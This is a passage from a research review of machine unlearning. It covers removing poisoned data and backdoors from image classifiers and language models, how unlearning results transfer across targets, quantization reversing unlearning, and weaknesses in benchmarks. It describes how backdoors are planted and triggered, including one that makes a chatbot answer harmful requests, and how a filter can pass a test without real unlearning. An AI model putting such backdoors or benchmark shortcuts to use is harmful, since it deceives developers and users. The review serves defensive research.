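The score is triggered accuracy, so trigger shifting can't explain the improvement. Potion did less well against harder triggers and larger datasets. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large picture collection, it reached 97.3 per cent for the white patch but 80.8 per cent for a faint wave pattern covering the whole picture. On the full 1,000-class collection, it reached 70.8 per cent for the patch. When the patch appeared in a randomly chosen corner, knowing one example did not help.

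Potion also needs the manipulation to be regular. The REM study tested methods on triggers, swapped classes and random mislabelling. Across the three, Potion reduced average accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89.9 to 53.1 per cent. REM first adds new neurons to the model, then uses NPO to remove the known poison from the original ones. Next, it retrains on all the data, steering the known poisoned examples through the same few new neurons, so that these neurons relearn the corruption instead of the original ones. Finally, it discards the new neurons. This corrected 81.2 per cent of predictions on the manipulated examples and kept accuracy on ordinary pictures at 90.5 per cent.

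All these results come from image classifiers, and methods for removing backdoors with unknown triggers are less mature for language models. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) uses a task vector learned from a small set of corrupted examples, which need not come from the training data. The method would suit a developer who has downloaded a model without its data, if they can produce examples of the corruption.

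### Tracing the poison from its effects

A developer may notice the backdoor before finding any poisoned data, for example when a model labels a stop sign as a speed limit. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one such mistake and searches for the training examples behind it. Like the search for documents responsible for toxicity, the method uses gradients to estimate each training example's influence on a prediction. This estimate alone often failed to find the poison, so the method also blurs, rotates or recolours the mislabelled picture, pairs it with a random label, and calculates the influence again. The influence of poisoned training pictures falls with almost every such change, while that of clean ones shows no consistent pattern. The method flags pictures whose influence drops sharply in nearly all the repetitions.

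The experiments covered three kinds of attack on each of two datasets. After retraining without the flagged pictures, the attack success rate was below 5 per cent in all six cases, compared with three cases for the best rival detectors.

The lists contained many clean pictures. For a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, the method found all 125 poisoned examples in the 100-class dataset, but only 2.9 per cent of the pictures it flagged were poisoned, so it must have flagged more than 4,000 clean ones. Retraining still worked well, because losing some clean pictures does little harm. SSD and SCRUB also removed the backdoors, but they lowered accuracy considerably. SSD works better than retraining when the list misses poisoned examples, while retraining is better when the list includes clean ones. A real list is likely to have both faults, so neither method is clearly the better choice.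 Clean examples can do damage even when they are listed by mistake, so an untrusted party who supplies the forget set can use it to attack the model.

The share of poison found also does not reliably predict whether retraining will work. The backdoor triggered by a pattern across the whole picture survived retraining unless the developer found nearly all the poisoned examples. In another attack, which alters pictures but not their labels, the method found only 19.4 per cent of the poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures. Removing those brought the attack success rate to zero, while removing the other 80.6 per cent instead left it at 100 per cent. The backdoor depended on only a few of the poisoned pictures. Goel and colleagues assumed that the developer finds a random sample, which would usually miss some of those pictures.

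Unlearning seems to work better when it starts from a mistake in the model's output. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead, one CIFAR-10 attack still succeeded 100 per cent of the time. A developer who finds a suspicious document but has never seen the backdoor triggered would therefore find it harder to remove the backdoor.

### When removing one backdoor removes others

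A developer who has neither poisoned examples nor a trigger can't use most of these methods. The method for language models in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (October 2026) still assumes that the defender knows the trigger. Bouger and colleagues asked whether removing a known backdoor could also remove an unknown one.

They used two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had eight backdoors, in four pairs: switching to French or German, describing something positively or negatively, writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and writing in capitals or in lower case. They planted these by training the models further on web text, poisoning 1 per cent of the examples for each backdoor. The exceptions were the French and German backdoors in the Gaperon models, which Gaperon's developers had planted during the original training.

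To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1 per cent of a new set of web texts and left the original continuation in place, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. They did this separately for each backdoor, always starting from the model with all eight backdoors, and then measured the attack success rates of the other seven. A control model received the same further training on text without triggers.

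The control model kept its backdoors, so further training on clean text does not explain the results. Removing one backdoor often weakened others, mostly in both directions:

- **Language and letter case.** In the larger Llama model, removing the German, capitals or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one.
- **Backdoors planted at different times.** In the larger Gaperon model, removing French also removed German, and the reverse. Removing either also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had planted much later, and removing that one weakened French and German.
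- **Fixed sentences.** Removing other kinds of backdoor left the two "MY NAME IS" backdoors almost fully active in the larger Llama model, and this pair behaved differently from the rest in every model. Even within the pair, the effect of each removal on the other was unequal.

General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, the larger Llama model scored 62.1 to 62.7 per cent after the removals, compared with 62.8 for the control.

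To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared what each removal changed inside the model. Suppose they want to know why removing German also removes French. They feed in texts with the French trigger and record the activations, the numbers that each component of the model produces, before and after a removal. The average change in each component gives a profile of the removal. They then compare the profile from removing German with the one from removing French itself:

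distance = sum over components of |change after removing German − change after removing French|

Removing French from a model with three components might change them by 0.6, 0.1 and 0. If removing German changes them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, its distance from French is 0.2. If removing "BOB" changes them by 0, 0.1 and 0.5, its distance from French is 1.1, and one would expect French to survive that removal.

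The measured distances fit this expectation. In the larger Llama model, the French backdoor stayed active until the distance fell below a certain level, then quickly stopped working. The rank correlation between distance and attack success rate, averaged over the backdoors, was 0.93 in this model, and the overall figure for the larger Gaperon model was 0.72. Removing other backdoors never brought the model close to the profile needed to remove "BOB". Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does.

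This explanation is plausible but partly circular. Once a model stops answering the French trigger in French, its activations on texts containing that trigger will tend to resemble those of a model whose French backdoor was removed directly. Many of the points in the correlation are also successive steps of the same training run, during which both numbers tend to fall. The distance measures the size of the changes in each component but not their direction, so two quite different removals could have a distance of zero. Calculating the distance also requires the trigger, so it can't be done for an unknown backdoor.

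The similarity of the triggers is a bigger concern. Each of the eight consisted of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", so the models may just have learned to ignore strange words in the middle of a text. The researchers replaced the trigger for positive descriptions with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor still weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. They tested only this pair, which they had not chosen for strong transfer, so the result is weak evidence either way.

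### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues propose using the effect as a defence. A developer would plant backdoors with known triggers, then remove them, hoping that any unknown backdoors would disappear too. Removing the lower-case backdoor they had planted in the larger Gaperon model weakened the French and German backdoors already there, which gives the proposal some support.

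*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a defence more directly. The unknown backdoor made a chatbot answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Without using that backdoor's trigger, the researchers planted a second backdoor with the same effect, triggered by the word "BadMagic". They then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing that word. The table gives the unknown backdoor's attack success rate, in per cent, in a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The last column is for ordinary training on refusals, without planting a second backdoor.

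| Unknown trigger | Before | After planting and removing "BadMagic" | After refusal training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 83.8 | 1.0 | 57.6 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 7.1 | 87.9 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 77.8 | 2.0 | 24.2 |

This largely addresses the concern about similar triggers, since learning to ignore strange words would not remove a backdoor triggered by Shakespearean style. The last column also shows that practice in refusing can't explain the whole improvement. The training did little harm to Llama and Qwen, but a Mistral model's score for helpful answers fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 10.

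A model could also do well in this table by refusing every prompt with an odd trigger. A test on mathematics problems rules that out for a different backdoor, which made the models give wrong answers. After the planted backdoor was removed, Llama's accuracy on problems with the unknown trigger rose from 2.0 to 70.5 per cent, close to its 72.0 per cent without a trigger.

The defence worked much less well when the two backdoors had different aims. Iwahana and colleagues planted one that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", then removed it. The success rate of the unknown backdoor for harmful requests fell from 79.8 to 61.6 per cent on Llama and from 82.8 to 48.5 per cent on Qwen, but did not fall on Mistral. Bouger and colleagues did find effects between backdoors with different aims, such as French and lower case, but both of these change the form of the whole text. Their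 backdoors that produced fixed sentences were the exception, and a backdoor that inserts a specific malicious command is probably more like those.

The defender therefore has to guess what the attacker wanted. This is feasible for common aims such as getting around refusals. A developer could also plant several backdoors with different aims, but Iwahana and colleagues have not tested this and expect it to require more resources and perhaps harm the model. If the attacker wanted a fixed output, the defender might have to guess the exact words. In Iwahana and colleagues' successful test with "You are stupid", both backdoors used the same phrase. An attacker who knows about the defence could also design a backdoor that changes the model's activations in an unusual way, and neither group tested such an attack.

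If the guess is wrong, the defender may not notice, because without the attacker's trigger they can measure only the backdoor they planted themselves. In the test where the two backdoors had different aims, the planted backdoor's success rate fell to 2 per cent or less on all three models, much as it did when the defence worked, but the attacker's backdoor still succeeded 48 to 84 per cent of the time.

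## Does success on one target or test carry over to another?

A developer with a good method for removing phone numbers may want to use it on slurs too. Few studies have tried the same methods on more than one kind of target. One of the most direct comparisons involves knowledge useful for building weapons, which is not among the four kinds covered in this report.

### A method for dangerous knowledge, tried on toxicity

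Atil and colleagues reused an RMU-like objective, designed to unlearn dangerous knowledge, to reduce toxicity. It lowered toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent, compared with 6 to 24 per cent for their own nine-layer objective.

Atil and colleagues explain the gap by where a network represents facts and toxicity. Earlier research found that models retrieve facts in a fairly orderly sequence. Information about the subject of a sentence is strongest in the early layers, information about the object is strongest in the early to middle layers, and the last token becomes important after that. Scrambling one layer, as RMU does, could plausibly interrupt this sequence. The toxicity direction, however, changes from layer to layer. In Llama, the directions at most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction. Removing toxicity at one layer therefore need not remove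 it at the next. Applying the toxicity objective to only one or two layers of Llama had little effect, and groups of three or more layers worked better on average.

This fits the explanation, but the two objectives also differ in other ways. For example, RMU acts on every token, while the toxicity objective acts only on the last. The study also doesn't report the reverse experiment, which would apply the toxicity objective to dangerous knowledge.

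Atil and colleagues summarize each result by multiplying forgetting by retained ability:

score = forgetting × (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

For toxicity, the overall score is forgetting, which is 1 minus the toxicity score, multiplied by accuracy corrected for guessing. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on MMLU, where guessing gives 0.25, and the corrected value can't fall below zero. A model with a toxicity of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.61 has a corrected accuracy of 0.48, so its overall score is 0.70 × 0.48, or 0.34. If unlearning lowers toxicity to 0.10 and leaves accuracy unchanged, the overall score rises to 0.90 × 0.48, or 0.43. For dangerous knowledge, forgetting is also corrected for guessing.

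| Model | Dangerous knowledge: before | RMU | Their method | Toxicity: before | RMU | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

These scores are useful only for comparing versions of the same model. Qwen scores 0.43 on toxicity before any unlearning, the same as Llama after unlearning.

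The table also weakens the contrast between dangerous knowledge and toxicity. RMU clearly improved the score for dangerous knowledge only on Mistral. On the other three models it did little for either target, so its failure on toxicity may have as much to do with its settings as with the target. The study's own method for dangerous knowledge scored zero on Llama, almost certainly because the model's general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing. The toxicity objective improved the score by only 0.02 or 0.03 on three of the four models. All the toxicity scores came from one classifier, which comes from the same dataset as the probes behind the toxicity objective, and this could favour that objective over RMU. The study is a good reason to retest a method before using it on a new target, but it is weak evidence about why methods fail to transfer.

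### Stories, personal data and biographies in one model

Comparisons between targets are hard to interpret when each target comes with its own model. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, in *LUME*, avoided this by putting three kinds of text into the same model:

- 393 short stories written by the language model Mixtral, as a stand-in for copyrighted works
- 405 biographies of invented people, with birthdays, phone numbers, email and home addresses, and US Social Security numbers
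- 589 real biographies from Wikipedia

One study fine-tuned two Olmo models until each had memorized all 1,387 documents, which were of three kinds, then used about half of each kind as the forget set. For every document, it tested whether the model could complete the text and answer questions about it. With standard settings, methods that failed on one kind of text also failed on the others. Gradient ascent reduced the scores for forgotten and retained documents of all three kinds to zero, even with a retain loss or a penalty for changed predictions. The retain loss later restored some of the retained material. NPO also lowered both sets of scores, but more slowly.

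*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on this benchmark. Twenty-four teams submitted code, and the organizers ran it on forget and retain sets that the teams had not seen. The table covers the five leading teams on the larger, seven-billion-parameter model. Each number is the harmonic mean of four published scores, which measure document completion and question answering on both the forget and retain sets. The ideal is 1.

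| Team | Main idea | Stories | Personal data | Real biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | Gradient ascent with a large retain set | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| ZJUKLAB | Merging two models unlearned at different strengths | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| YNU | Random answers, then gradient ascent and retraining in turn | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | A version of RMU on three layers | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
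| ishumei-Chinchunmei | A forget loss that cannot grow without limit | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The ZJUKLAB and YNU rows appear to be swapped in the published breakdown by task, since the twelve scores in each row average to the other team's overall result. The table above corrects this.

The three leading teams beat the other two on every kind of text, but the order within each group depended on the text. AILS-NTUA did as well as anyone on personal data but was far behind ZJUKLAB on the stories. Of the last two teams, the RMU team was slightly ahead on stories and behind on everything else.

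In the RMU team's run, the same setting was too strong for personal data and too weak for stories. The run scored almost perfectly on forgetting personal data (0.99 for completing documents and 1.00 for questions), but only 0.29 and 0.17 on retaining other people's data. On the stories, it scored only 0.59 and 0.42 for forgetting.

Ramakrishna and colleagues consider personal data the easiest of the three kinds of text because the answers are short facts. All the teams knew the three kinds in advance and could tune their methods for them, so the results don't show how a method tuned for one target performs on another. The stories are only 150 to 200 words long and, unlike a famous song, exist nowhere else. The benchmark contains no toxic text or backdoors.

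The overall winner depended on yet another test. The final score averages the result for the three kinds of text, accuracy on MMLU, and a membership score:

membership score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

ZJUKLAB scored 0.944 on the texts but 0.048 on membership, so its AUC must have been either about 0.98, which would mean that the documents were still recognizable as training data, or about 0.02, which would mean that the method had overshot. AILS-NTUA won with 0.827 on the texts and 0.847 on membership, but ZJUKLAB would have come first without the membership score. The membership test used only the real biographies, so it provides little information about whether the stories or phone numbers had left traces.

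### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that it can also undo unlearning. With N bits, each weight w in a group is rounded to the nearest multiple of a step size:

step = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N − 1)

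If the largest weight is 200, the gap between rounded values is 25 with four bits and about 1.6 with eight. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 34. With four bits, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. With eight bits, they round to about 29.7 and 34.4, so the change survives. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to protect the rest of the model, and four-bit rounding can erase many of them.

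For the Harry Potter novels in MUSE, these are the recitation scores before and after rounding to four bits:

| Model | Full precision | Four bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.4 | 66.0 |

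Averaged over the novels and news articles, unlearning methods that protect retained data left 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge in the model at full precision and 83 per cent when its weights were rounded to four bits. Rounding to eight bits changed little.

Hu and colleagues repeated the test on their Fake Private Information dataset and found almost no such effect. They measured errors in years of birth and social insurance numbers after four unlearning methods, and four-bit rounding changed no average error by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rounding even made some of the remaining traces harder to detect. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions, an auditor who picked the least likely digits recovered the insurance numbers with an error of 0.11 at full precision but 0.80 at four bits.

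Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because general facts support one another, whereas one person's insurance number reveals nothing about another's. This may be part of the reason, but the size of the changes to the model may matter as much. Hu and colleagues used learning rates of 0.0002 or 0.0005, while the standard rate for unlearning on MUSE is 0.00001. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues trained small add-on modules, which usually need higher rates. Still, Zhang and colleagues' explanation implies that larger changes should survive rounding. When Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and changed only the most relevant parts of the model, NPO with a retain loss kept recitation of the novels at zero even when the model was rounded to four bits.

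### Small changes to the questions

A result may not even carry over to a slightly different version of the same test. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) made harmless changes to popular benchmarks, without using attack techniques.

One test on TOFU put a question about a forgotten author and a question about a retained author in the same prompt. A model retrained without the forgotten author invented an answer about that author and answered correctly about the retained one. A model trained to refuse questions about the forgotten authors often refused both questions. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material, sometimes answered both correctly. Gradient ascent had scored worse on the original test, but its scores hardly changed when the questions were paired.

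They also altered multiple-choice questions that a model should still be able to answer after RMU had removed dangerous knowledge. In each question, they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget set. The original model generally did slightly better on the altered questions, but the unlearned model's accuracy fell by 28 per cent, to near chance.

A third experiment showed that a method can easily pass a test without unlearning anything. In TOFU, nearly every question or answer contains the full name of the author it is about. A filter that substituted a refusal whenever it found a name meant to be forgotten blocked at least 99.7 per cent of the forbidden answers and none of the permitted ones. ECO's classifier for dangerous knowledge had learned a similar shortcut, because the test software introduced many of the harmless questions with the word "college". Without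 that introduction, the classifier was right only 37 per cent of the time.

These experiments show that an unlearning method can score well on a fixed list of questions by changing how the model responds to that particular test. They covered only a few methods, all from 2024 or earlier, so other good benchmark scores may not be fragile.

### Which measures hold up?

Dorna and colleagues tested and compared 12 measures of what information a model retains about TOFU authors targeted for unlearning. They used their framework, OpenUnlearning, which runs methods from different papers with shared code.

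A good measure should first distinguish models that learned the facts from models that didn't. To test this, researchers trained 30 models of each kind, using texts in varied formats, and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model that learned the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't. They call this faithfulness.

A good measure should also not classify a model as unlearned if the knowledge soon returns. The researchers took several hundred unlearned models and excluded those that had lost more than 20 per cent of their utility. For each measure, they kept the models that scored as unlearned, then rounded their weights to four bits or trained them again on the forgotten facts. For the retraining test, they divided the retrained reference's gain in score by the unlearned model's gain. If the reference gains 0.2 and the unlearned model 0.4, the result is 0.5,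 which suggests that the unlearned model was recovering the facts rather than learning them afresh.

| Measure | Overall | Faithfulness | Rounding | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
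| Membership inference with Min-K | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, which ranked first, measures how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest correctly. Exact memorization is essentially the memorization accuracy that Jang and colleagues used. Membership tests distinguished the two groups of trained models well, but their results on unlearned models often changed after rounding.

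This ranking may not carry over to other targets either. Dorna and colleagues tested only a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. Min-K scored 0.93 for faithfulness in that test, but in *PrivUn* it failed to detect Enron emails that the model had certainly trained on. Extraction strength also requires a known correct answer, which exists for a phone number or a song but not for toxicity.

They also used the framework to rank eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO came first with 0.53, just ahead of RMU with 0.52, while NPO scored only 0.15. NPO forgot more than SimNPO and kept almost all its utility, but its privacy score, which comes from membership tests, was 0.06. Without the privacy score, NPO's harmonic mean is 0.68 and SimNPO's is 0.48. The published order therefore depends heavily on the membership tests, which proved least stable.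 Leaving privacy out would not solve this, because gradient ascent with a retain loss would then come first with 0.87, even though it forgets far more than the retrained reference does.

The ranking of methods also changes with the target. On CleanSlate's songs and books, SimNPO suppressed far less than UNDIAL when the forget set came from a search, though the settings differed. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments on poisoned data, whether a method worked depended on the kind of poison.

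### Forgetting in one language

For *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, researchers taught models facts from TOFU and LUME in one language, removed them in the same language, and measured the average probability of the correct answer in many others. For each language, the share of the learned knowledge that remains is

(probability after unlearning − reference) / (probability before unlearning − reference)

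where "reference" stands for the retrained reference's probability. If the probability falls from 0.85 to 0.25 and the reference gives 0.05, then 0.20/0.80, or 25 per cent, remains. These are the averages over 27 starting languages and three families of models, in per cent:

| Method | Removed in the language used for unlearning | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Remaining in the worst language |
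|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 99.7 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

The three methods look equally good in the language used for unlearning, so testing only in that language would not show how much they differ in others. Part of gradient ascent's lead comes from overshooting, since it pushed the average probability in the other languages below the reference.

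RMU removed 91 per cent of the knowledge on average when only the question was translated, but only 64 per cent when the answer was translated too. Unlearning in every language did more damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in several languages, so the researchers developed a way to choose a few languages from which unlearning spreads well to the others. Choosing three of six languages this way reduced the knowledge left in the other three by 8 to 27 per cent compared with an average choice. In a test of written answers, models unlearned this way still revealed the whole fact about a quarter of the time.

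Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, found much less leakage. They unlearned two TOFU authors in a three-billion-parameter Llama model, then asked the same 40 questions in seven other languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. Only 2.95 per cent of the answers leaked information. But when another model repeatedly rewrote English prompts to extract the information, it succeeded 73 to 84 per cent of the time, even on models with nearly ideal forget quality.

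The two studies measured different things, since a correct answer can become more probable without the model writing it. The choice of model may also matter. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Llama models that had learned a fact in one language could give it in about 30 per cent of the other languages, compared with 65 per cent for the Aya and Qwen models. A model that never learned to state a fact in Japanese will pass an unlearning test in Japanese whether or not unlearning worked.

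### One benchmark or several?

The strongest argument for a common benchmark is that comparisons between targets are hard to interpret without one. Dorna and colleagues found that researchers had implemented NPO differently for TOFU and MUSE, and had introduced RMU only for dangerous knowledge. If a method does well on one target and badly on another, the cause could be the target, the code, or the effort spent on tuning. In their own comparison, they gave every method the same number of tuning runs. The two quantization studies are another example, since they could have separated the effects of the data and the learning rate by unlearning both kinds of text in one model.

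The argument for separate benchmarks is that the targets need different measures. Counting wrong digits works for an insurance number but not for abusive text, and a backdoor test needs inputs that contain the trigger. A shared benchmark that scored all four targets with ROUGE would be easy to run but almost meaningless for two of them. Thaker and colleagues add that a leaderboard encourages researchers to tailor methods to its questions, and a single popular benchmark would probably make this worse.

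The two arguments are compatible if researchers share the models, code, tuning budget and stress tests but report each target with its own measures. LUME comes closest, though it covers only personal data and a stand-in for copyrighted text. The three benchmarks in OpenUnlearning don't test toxicity or backdoors either. Separate results are more useful to a developer handling a particular request. In the SemEval competition, the RMU team's overall score of 0.387 didn't show how differently its method worked on the three kinds of text.
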